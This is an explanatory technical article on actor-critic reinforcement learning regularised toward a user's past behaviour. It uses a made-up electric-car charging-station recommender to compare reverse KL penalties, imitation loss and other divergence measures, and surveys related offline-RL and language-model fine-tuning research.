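# Actor-critic methods regularised toward a user's past behaviour

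## Background: an actor, a critic and a record of past choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Actor-critic methods split this work between two models. The actor picks actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. A preference regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that also pulls the actor toward a particular person's past choices.

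Recommending charging stations to drivers of electric cars is a simple example. Most drivers have favourites. In *Coupling User Preference with External Rewards*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2022) report that, in their data on 44 stations in the Scottish city of Dundee, over 80% of cars kept returning to eight stations or fewer. On a given evening, a driver's favourite may have a long queue while another station nearby is empty. A recommender that only copies the driver's history would still choose the favourite, while one that considers only waiting time and distance would choose the empty station, which the driver may have avoided for years for a reason missing from the data. Li and colleagues trained an actor for each driver on a weighted mix of two goals, matching the driver's past choices and keeping waiting time and distance low.

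A made-up example of a driver choosing among three charging stations shows the conflict. The table gives each station's share of the driver's past visits and a critic's estimate of the long-run reward from charging there tonight (higher is better).

| Station | Share of past visits | Critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −2 |
| B | 0.25 | −1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 |

Choosing stations in the same proportions as the driver did in the past gives an average value of −1.65. Always going to C gives 0 if the critic is right, but the driver has picked C only one time in twenty.

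### The terms, and one training step

A state $s$ is the information used to make a decision, which here is the battery level, the hour, the car's location and the queues. An action $a$ is the choice of a station. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, $r$. In the charging case the reward is external, meaning that the designer sets it to favour short waits and short drives, without considering the driver's habits. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

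Rewards arrive over time, and a choice that looks good tonight can leave the car badly placed tomorrow. So the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. Li and colleagues use 0.99, so a wait ten charging stops ahead counts about 90% as much as a wait now. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the field's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

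The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It obeys a recursion that makes it learnable from single steps: it equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average of $Q^\pi(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is an action sampled from the policy at $s'$. The critic is a model, usually a neural network, that approximates $Q^\pi$. The actor is a second model, with parameters $\theta$, that represents the policy being trained.

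The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the generic training loop, which alternates between updating the critic and updating the actor. To update the critic, the algorithm takes a stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$, draws a next action $a'$ from the current actor, forms the target $y = r + \gamma \bar{Q}(s',a')$, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. Here $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which many implementations use so that the target does not move with every adjustment. Suppose the critic's estimate for station B is −1, the driver charges there for a reward of −0.4, the copy's estimate for the next action is −0.8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then −0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.12. The difference of −0.12 between target and estimate is the temporal-difference error, and a step one tenth of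 the way to the target moves the estimate for B to −1.012.

On the actor's turn the algorithm takes a state, draws an action from the actor, and computes the action's advantage $\hat{A}(s,a)$: its Q-value minus the average Q-value over everything the actor might do in that state. It then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; \hat{A}(s,a)$$

which makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less so.

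The actor starts as an exact copy of the made-up driver's record. It has one adjustable score per station and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate each score, divide by the total). Against the average of −1.65, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.35, +0.65 and +1.65. For a softmax actor, the average change in each score is proportional to the station's probability times its advantage, so a step of size one moves the scores by about −0.25, +0.16 and +0.08. The new probabilities are roughly 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. C has by far the largest advantage, but its score rises less than B's because the actor so rarely picks it. With more steps and nothing to keep it close to the record, this actor ends up recommending C almost every time.

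### Learning from a fixed log

The loop as described assumes that the program can act, observe the result and add it to its data. Levine and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In online learning, the newest policy collects the data that train it. Ordinary off-policy learning also keeps data from earlier policies in a growing store. In offline learning, someone collects a dataset once, and the program trains on it without acting in the world until deployment. Offline learning suits settings where experiments affect real people. A half-trained recommender wastes drivers' evenings, and Levine and colleagues note that clinicians would not let a half-trained policy treat patients.

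To improve on the recorded behaviour, the program has to act differently, so the critic must rate actions on which it had little or no training data. Levine and colleagues call the general problem distributional shift, which means that a model trained on one distribution of situations and actions is used on another. One remedy they mention is to limit how far the learned policy may depart from the policy that produced the data.

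The name for that policy is the behaviour policy, the unknown rule that produced the recorded actions. It need not be one person's rule. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the distribution of actions given states in the dataset, which exists even when several different people or programs contributed. What a designer can actually get hold of is an estimate, the cloned policy, which behaviour cloning produces: supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the correct answer. In symbols, the cloned policy is

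$$\hat{\pi}_b = \arg\max_{\hat{\pi}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{\pi}(a|s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log. If the model ignores the state altogether, the solution is just the table of shares: 0.70, 0.25, 0.05.

Using the clone as the recommender would reproduce the queue at station A, and the clone can also drift from the user's past behaviour. Levine and colleagues restate a bound due to Ross and co-workers on a clone that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the kinds of situation that its training data cover. Over $H$ consecutive decisions, its expected mistakes can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar situations where the low error rate no longer holds. If an expert also labels the situations that the clone itself gets into, the growth is only $H\varepsilon$. At a 1% error rate and 20 decisions, ignoring a constant that both bounds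 share, that is 4 mistakes against 0.2. These are worst cases, and a driver who charges twice a week gives a clone plenty of chances to recover, but they show that a clone that closely matches the record in training can still stray from it in use.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A penalty for leaving recorded behaviour needs a measure of departure. Two are standard, and they are close relatives. The cross-entropy of a distribution $q$ under a distribution $p$ is

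$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

It is large when things that $p$ makes common are things that $q$ makes rare. Behaviour cloning minimises exactly this, with the record as $p$ and the model as $q$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the part that no choice of $q$ could remove:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p,q) - H(p,p)$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the usual sense, since swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value.

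Take a driver with two stations who has used one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%, and an actor that recommends each half the time. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{record}\,\|\,\text{actor}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{actor}\,\|\,\text{record}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The gap widens quickly as the record gets more lopsided. When the shares are 99% and 1%, the values are 0.64 and 1.61. As the rare station's share goes to zero, the first value approaches 0.69 while the second grows without limit.

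This asymmetry matters because methods in the literature apply the measure in different directions. The reverse KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{actor}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, compares the actor with a reference policy, often the cloned policy, and heavily penalises actions that the reference policy almost never takes. The imitation loss is the cross-entropy of the recorded actions under the actor. It becomes very large when the actor gives almost no probability to something the user did, but it penalises new stations fairly lightly. If an actor puts half its probability on a station the driver has never visited and the other half on the one the driver always uses, the loss is only 0.69. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) describes the same asymmetry in terms of peaks. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$ tends to spread the model over all the target's peaks, including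 small ones, whereas minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$ tends to concentrate it on the high ones.

### Why pull a policy toward the record at all

There are three separate reasons to do it, and they can come apart.

The record may be evidence of what the user wants. The driver may go to A because it has a café or good lighting, or because it is on the way to a school, and the reward includes none of this. If so, the driver loses something the reward doesn't measure when a recommendation departs from the record, and the regulariser would belong in the objective even if the critic were perfect. The weakness of this view is that people also repeat choices out of ignorance. A driver who doesn't know that C has doubled its number of chargers leaves the same record as one who dislikes C.

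A different reason is that the record indicates where the critic can be trusted. If the shares in the table come from 100 visits, the attractive value of 0 for station C is based on only five of them. Wu and colleagues describe the intuition behind much offline work, which is that actions missing from the data are more likely to get overestimated values. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) explains that taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours those that are too high. A program that can act will try the overrated option, and the disappointing result will correct the critic, but a program that learns from a fixed log can't discover the error this way. This argument doesn't depend on the driver's tastes, and a few dozen more visits to C would largely resolve the problem.

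The reward itself may also be wrong. Suppose it counts minutes but leaves out price, and C is expensive. A more accurate critic would then only steer the driver to C more reliably. Staying near past behaviour, which the driver at least tolerated, may limit the harm. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) faced this problem with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a reward model on human judgements of short passages and used it to train a language model. They added a KL penalty toward the original model, partly to keep the new one within the range where the reward model was valid. In one test, where the reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment, they expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text.

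A single penalty can do several of these jobs at once. Ziegler and colleagues also call theirs part of the definition of the task, because their human judges rated only style and the penalty had to supply coherence and relevance to the topic. That is much closer to treating the reference policy as evidence of what people want. (They list a further benefit, that the penalty keeps the model's output varied.)

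Still, the reasons call for different reference policies. If the aim is to respect preferences, the reference should be this driver's own history. If the aim is to have the critic judge only choices like those in its training data, the reference should match that data, which could include thousands of other drivers. If the aim is to protect against a bad reward, any policy that people already know to be tolerable is enough. In the charging case, one log may serve all three aims, which makes it easy to credit a regulariser with a protection it doesn't provide.

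### Where the design comes from

The oldest strand of this work comes from robotics. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, credit the combination to Clouse and Utgoff and, independently, to Benbrahim and Franklin, who used pretrained controllers as "guardians" for a two-legged robot. In their own version, a number $k$ between 0 and 1 blends the actor's action with a supervisor's, and the same $k$ divides the actor's training between the critic's signal and the supervisor's correction. The system relies on the supervisor while the critic's estimates are still poor. In a simulated ship-steering task, the supervisor was a crude rule that took 1,111 seconds to reach a goal the best route reaches in 537, and the actor gradually took over as it learned to do better. Control theory has a similar trade-off. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009),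 in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, build on work by Todorov and penalise control by the KL divergence of the system's behaviour from how it would behave if left alone. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* writes the resulting objective as reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from a default policy, so that only reward matters when $\lambda$ is zero and only the divergence matters when it is infinite. Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to offline learning from a log of human conversations, with a pretrained language model as the reference policy. In the same year, Wu and colleagues gathered this and related methods into one framework, behaviour regularised actor-critic. Ziegler and colleagues cite Jaques's work as the model for their own penalty, and fine-tuning language models became the best-known use of the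 method. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes such a penalty as the usual practice and proposes weighting it by how certain the pretrained model is, so that the new model can explore more freely where the old one was unsure. The weighted penalty did better than the standard one on arithmetic problems with longer numbers than the pretrained model had learned to add.

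## The combined objective and the policy it produces

In the charging example, an actor that follows the critic alone ends up recommending station C almost every time. Adding a preference regulariser changes the policy the actor ends up with. For a single decision with fixed critic values, that policy has an exact formula, which depends on whether the designer adds a reverse KL penalty or an imitation loss. The calculations use the made-up driver's numbers, with critic's values $Q$ of −2, −1 and 0 for stations A, B and C, and past shares $\beta(a)$ of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. They assume that the actor can represent any set of probabilities, which is true of three adjustable scores but not of every model.

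### The optimum under a reverse KL penalty

With the driver's past shares as the reference policy, the objective is expected value minus $\alpha$ times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Since $Q(a)$ equals $\alpha \log e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, both terms fit inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\alpha \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}$$

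This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ fixes that, and gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\beta(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}, \qquad J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and its score is $\alpha \log Z$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula by splitting the penalty into an entropy term and an expected log-probability under the reference. The resulting objective is strictly concave, which also guarantees a single maximum.

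At $\alpha = 1$ the multipliers $e^{Q}$ for A, B and C are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying the shares by these gives 0.095, 0.092 and 0.050, and dividing by their sum, 0.237, gives a policy of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. This policy scores $\log 0.237 = -1.44$, while repeating the driver's record scores −1.65. Always choosing C has the highest expected value, 0, but scores −3.00 because of the $\log 20$ penalty.

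| α | A | B | C | Expected value | KL(actor from record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −1.56 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | −1.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 2.54 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

Comparing two stations removes $Z$ from the formula. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio as their main tool:

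$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a_1)}{\pi^*(a_2)} = \log\frac{\beta(a_1)}{\beta(a_2)} + \frac{Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)}{\alpha}$$

One station overtakes another at a specific value of the coefficient $\alpha$. In the example, A ranks first when $\alpha$ is above 0.97, B when it is between 0.62 and 0.97, and C when it is below 0.62. In the middle range, the recommender's top choice is neither the driver's favourite nor the critic's.

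If the critic assigns two stations the same value, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the driver's past behaviour for every $\alpha$. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a defect in language models, where a correct but unusual answer never becomes more likely relative to an equally correct common one. For a recommender it looks more like the intended behaviour, since the driver's habits determine how often each of two equally valued stations is chosen.

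The same formula makes small coefficients risky. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at a coefficient of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two equally familiar options $2.6 \times 10^{43}$ times more likely. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the optimum depends on the reward and the coefficient only through their ratio, so a value of $\alpha$ can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

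### The same policy from a limit on departure

A designer may find it more natural to cap how far the actor can move, maximising expected value subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) \le \delta$. This constrained problem has the same solutions as the penalised one.

The $\alpha = 1$ policy has a divergence of 0.25, and no policy with a divergence of at most 0.25 has a higher expected value. Any such policy has a penalty no larger than that of the $\alpha = 1$ policy, so a higher expected value would give it a higher penalised score, which is impossible because the $\alpha = 1$ policy already has the highest. Conversely, the divergence falls continuously from 3.00 to 0 as $\alpha$ rises from zero, so every divergence limit in that range corresponds to some value of $\alpha$.

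The coefficient $\alpha$ is also the approximate rate at which expected value rises with divergence. Near the solution for a given $\alpha$, loosening the limit slightly raises expected value by about $\alpha$ for each unit of extra divergence. The first steps away from the record therefore gain the most value per unit of divergence. Going from the record to the $\alpha = 4$ policy gains 0.09 in value for about 0.01 of divergence, while going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.25$ gains 1.10 but adds 2.28 of divergence.

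Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) work with the limit directly in *BRAC+*, a refinement of behaviour regularised actor-critic. Their algorithm adjusts the coefficient during training by dual gradient descent, raising $\alpha$ when the measured divergence is over the limit and lowering it when the divergence is under. They do this because a designer can't tell from a fixed coefficient what the actual divergence will be. The limit applies to the average over all recorded states, so the actor can stay close to habit on most evenings and depart further from it on the few when the queue at A is terrible. To cap the divergence on every evening, a designer would need a separate coefficient for each state.

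By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) sets out, no option's probability can differ between two distributions by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL limit of 0.02 therefore guarantees that no station's share moves by more than ten percentage points. At $\alpha = 1$, the inequality guarantees that no share moves by more than 35 points, and the largest actual move is a 30-point drop in A's share.

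### The reference policy as a prior

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the method. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal and set the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward. This works when rewards are never positive, as with the charging values. At $\alpha = 1$, a visit to A has a 0.14 chance of counting as optimal, a visit to B 0.37 and a visit to C 1. If a station is drawn from the driver's history and the choice turns out to be optimal, the probabilities that it was A, B or C are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The prior odds of C against A were 1 to 14, and learning that the choice was optimal multiplies them by $e^2$, about 7.4, to give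 roughly 1 to 1.9.

On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard approximation method. The score $J(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the log-probability (−1.44 here) that a choice drawn from the prior is optimal, and raising the score moves the actor toward the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues use the reading to criticise the view of fine-tuning as reward maximisation. A language model that optimally maximises expected reward alone puts all probability on the highest-scoring text. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because the objective has no term for variety. They then offer what they call a double dissociation: reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning, such as Generative Distributional Control, get results comparable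 to KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the successful methods work because of the divergence.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the criticism to how the policy changes during training. The effect that made B gain more than C in the charging actor's first step also makes the policy increasingly favour whichever of several equally good options starts out slightly more probable. They argue that a KL penalty only opposes this effect and needs careful tuning. They instead divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that final probabilities are proportional to rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region, while theirs covered all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from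 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

It is less clear how much of this matters for a driver. Somebody who needs a charge tonight goes to one station, so always recommending the best one would be fine if the values were right and complete. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a similar point for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the best output, but they reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is. For charging, the stronger reason to keep the prior is that the values may leave out something the driver cares about.

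The Bayesian reading also has gaps. Korbak and colleagues say that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as the coefficient, and that it doesn't explain why reward is observed to grow roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training. With a learned critic, there is another problem. Bayes' rule should give less weight to weak evidence, but $e^{Q/\alpha}$ uses the critic's estimate as is, so C's value of 0 has the same effect whether it rests on five visits or five thousand.

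### The optimum under an imitation loss

Li and colleagues' kind of objective divides its weight between reward and agreement with the record. With history weight $\varepsilon$, it is

$$J(\pi) = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_a \beta(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The second sum is the negative of the imitation loss. Minimising the imitation loss is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{record}\,\|\,\text{actor})$, called the forward KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves this equivalence for language models trained on demonstrations.

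Giving station $a$ a little more probability raises the objective at the rate $(1-\varepsilon)Q(a) + \varepsilon\beta(a)/\pi(a)$. At the best policy this rate must be equal across stations, since otherwise shifting probability toward the higher rate would help. Calling the common rate $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$ and solving for the probability gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{c\,\beta(a)}{\mu - Q(a)}, \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

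The number $\mu$ must exceed the largest critic value, and raising it lowers every probability, so exactly one $\mu$ makes them sum to one. It has no neat formula, but a simple numerical search finds it. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\mu \approx 0.113$, and the probabilities are 0.70/2.113, 0.25/1.113 and 0.05/0.113, or about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44.

| ε | c | A | B | C | Expected value | KL(record from actor) |
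|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 | −1.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.24 | 1.67 |

The ratio $c$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in the reverse KL penalty, and when both are 4 the two policies are nearly identical. The policies differ more as the pull toward past behaviour weakens. With both at 1, C has a probability of 0.44 under the imitation loss and 0.21 under the reverse KL penalty. With both at 0.25, C is by far the most likely choice under either method, but A has a probability of about 0.09 under the imitation loss and less than 0.005 under the penalty.

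The imitation loss thus lets the actor shift toward a rare station sooner, and it also protects the driver's regular stations better. A recorded station whose value is $\Delta$ below the best one keeps a probability of at least $c\beta/(c+\Delta)$, which is 0.23 for A at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. As the history weight shrinks, A's probability falls roughly in proportion to it, whereas under the reverse KL penalty it falls exponentially in $1/\alpha$. A also stays ahead of B under the imitation loss, with at least 1.4 times B's probability at every $\varepsilon$.

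*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a reward transformation that makes the two optima the same. In the charging example, the imitation loss has the same solution as a reverse KL penalty with coefficient 1 and $-\log(\mu - Q)$ in place of $Q$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.64 and stretches the gap between B and C from 1 to 2.29. Choosing the KL direction therefore works like choosing how much extra value to give the top-rated station. The correspondence holds only for stations that appear in the record.

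### A station the driver has never used

If the driver's shares were 0.70, 0.30 and 0, so that C had never had a visit, and the critic's values stayed the same, C's probability under the reverse KL penalty would be $0 \times e^{0} / Z$, which is zero at every $\alpha$. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the convention that the divergence is infinite for any actor that gives positive probability to something with zero probability under the reference policy.

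The imitation loss has no term for C because it sums only over stations the driver has used. With a history weight of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, lowering $\mu$ to its minimum, C's value of 0, gives A a probability of 0.35 and B 0.30. The remaining 0.35 is best assigned to C. The resulting policy is (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so more than a third of the time the system recommends a station the driver has never visited. If the history weight were above about 0.61, the system would never recommend C. At a weight of 0.2, it would recommend C 84% of the time.

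GX-Chen and colleagues note that if several unseen options share the highest reward, the forward KL objective doesn't determine how the optimal policy splits probability among them. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, point out that a log has no information about the rewards of unseen actions. Unless the rewards of different actions are related in some known way, the data may therefore not be enough to identify the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, this happens when $c$ is below 1, meaning history has less than half the weight. To avoid the problem, they restrict the actor to actions that the reference policy takes.

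*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the same contrast with continuous outputs. It starts from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts the whole distribution slightly, which is harmless, and moves 5% of the probability to a new peak six units away. Adding the peak raises the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. As the peak moves further out, the forward KL stays flat while the reverse KL grows with the square of the distance. When the harmless shift is larger, adding the peak raises the forward KL from 2.000 to 2.051, which is too small an increase to tell from sampling noise with 2,048 samples. Somebody watching only the imitation loss could therefore miss that an actor had started making a new kind of recommendation.

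The reverse KL penalty is the safer choice if the designer doubts the critic's accuracy, because the critic's estimate for C has never been checked against an actual visit. The imitation loss is better for keeping the driver's established stations available while allowing new ones.

The reverse KL penalty bans an action absolutely only if its reference probability is exactly zero, and a cloned policy with a softmax output never gives zero. A tiny error in the clone can therefore undo the protection if the coefficient $\alpha$ is small. Suppose the clone assigns C a probability of 0.001 and lowers B's probability by the same amount. The optimum then gives C a probability of about 15% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and about 99% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

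### Which peaks survive

Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. When a simple model is fitted to a complicated target, minimising the reverse KL tends to concentrate the model on the target's high peaks, while minimising the forward KL tends to spread it over all of them. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates this with a single-peaked model and a two-peaked target. The model can miss one peak under the reverse KL because there is no penalty where the model puts no probability.

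For a recommender, covering both peaks can produce advice that doesn't suit the user. Suppose the system also suggests an hour, and a driver charges around 8:00 half the time and around 18:00 the other half, with a standard deviation of one hour around each. An actor that can only represent one bell curve minimises the imitation loss by matching the overall mean and spread, which makes 13:00 its most likely suggestion, with a standard deviation of 5.1 hours. About 30% of its suggestions fall between 11:00 and 15:00, but only about one in a thousand of the driver's charges does. Minimising the reverse KL would instead concentrate the suggestions around either the morning or the evening, and might drop the other habit completely.

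The problem in this example comes from restricting the policy to one bell curve. GX-Chen and colleagues show in simulations that a flexible model, with a separate adjustable probability for each option, recovers every peak of the target under either direction of the KL divergence. The charging actor with three scores is such a model, so under the reverse KL penalty it never drops a recorded station entirely, though it may give one a negligible probability. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) treats the two directions as the ends of a continuous family, the α-divergences (this α is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). A designer can choose a point between them to balance coverage against precision.

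### Other measures of departure

The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a (\pi(a)-\beta(a))^2/\beta(a)$, penalises rare actions more heavily than the reverse KL does. Always choosing C incurs a penalty of 19 under chi-squared and 3.0 under the reverse KL. The penalised optimum multiplies each past share by a factor that is linear in the critic's value, with negative results set to zero. The chi-squared penalty, the reverse KL penalty and the imitation loss agree for small departures from past behaviour when their coefficients are one half, 1 and 1. At these strengths, the chi-squared policy is (0.46, 0.41, 0.13). Its linear factor gives C a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the reverse KL's exponential factor and 0.44 for the imitation loss's reciprocal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, lists chi-squared among the ways to imitate demonstrations,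 and its heavier penalty on rare actions also matters when the reward is wrong.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it measures how much probability has to move to turn one into the other. A penalty on it produces all-or-nothing changes. Moving probability from A to C gains 2 per unit, and moving it from B to C gains 1. If the penalty per unit is 1.5, the best policy moves all of A's probability to C and leaves B unchanged, giving (0, 0.25, 0.75). The policy abruptly stops choosing the driver's favourite station, so total variation is a poor choice for respecting habits, even though its scale is the easiest to understand.

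Squared error can be applied to either probabilities or continuous actions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies it to probabilities, where it behaves like a KL divergence when the distributions are close and stays finite when they are far apart. That keeps training stable, but it removes the infinite penalty that stops the reverse KL actor from using unseen actions. For continuous actions, such as a charging hour, squared error compares the suggestion with what the driver did, which matches the imitation loss for a bell curve of fixed width. *FERPO* (2026) notes that the two KL directions are equal for bell curves with the same covariance, so the direction makes no difference if the driver's behaviour has one peak of that width. If the behaviour has two peaks, minimising squared error leads to the average, and the actor recommends 13:00 again.

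Maximum mean discrepancy compares two sets of samples using a similarity function. It adds the average similarity of pairs within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs across the sets. It needs only samples from the driver's record, so there is no need to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. However, Zhang and colleagues found that it fails on behaviour with two peaks. Their behaviour policy had 30% of its probability around −2 and 70% around 2, and the actor was a narrow bell curve whose centre could move. The discrepancy was lowest with the centre near zero, where the behaviour policy had little density. They therefore preferred the KL divergence from actor to behaviour policy.

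### Recent theory on the two directions

Researchers still disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities, and less on direction. They also prove that following the gradient of a forward KL penalty isn't the same as minimising a forward KL toward any fixed target, so the textbook intuitions don't necessarily apply. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives direction a larger role, attributing collapse to the reverse KL structure of the usual objective when the model can't represent its target exactly. It suggests that a forward KL aimed at the target could avoid this collapse.

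These positions are compatible, as far as I can reconstruct the formulas, because they concern different divergences.

GX-Chen and colleagues study a penalty that measures distance from the reference policy, while *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* is about distance from the ideal final policy. A designer could pair either kind of penalty with either way of approaching the optimum.

Two theorems describe the limits of a fixed penalty. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a KL penalty leaves nearly all the probability on one strategy once the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to the coefficient. In the charging example, the reverse KL penalty gives C 99% when $\alpha$ falls to about 0.16. The imitation loss does so only when $c$ falls to about 0.017, so changing the direction lowers the threshold about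 tenfold but does not remove it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, at any positive coefficient, a penalty in either direction keeps the best policy's chance of a correct answer below one, because it also preserves some of the reference policy's mistakes.

In experiments with language models, the reverse KL has mostly worked better than the forward KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it did better on mathematical reasoning with a small model, probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports steadier training but lower final performance with the forward KL, though the penalty there kept the model close to a recent version of itself. These results don't transfer directly to a recommender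 that should preserve a driver's less frequent habits, because it may benefit from the extra variety.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with the forward KL, twice the data is enough to halve the shortfall from the best achievable score, provided the record covers the actions that the best regularised policy takes. Earlier analyses required four times the data, although twice was already known to be enough for the reverse KL. General results for other divergences did not cover the forward KL because they rely on a curvature that, in this case, shrinks with the rarest action's reference probability. The shortfall includes the regularisation term, so the guarantee isn't directly about waiting times, and its advantage over the earlier analyses disappears as the regularisation weakens.

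Unlike the Bayesian formula, their algorithm also lowers each estimated reward before solving for the policy. The deduction is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations. With 70 visits to A and five to C, it is 3.7 times as large for C as for A, so a good score from a handful of visits counts for less. The proofs cover single decisions and assume that the model class contains the true reward function. Zhao and colleagues leave sequences of decisions as an open problem.

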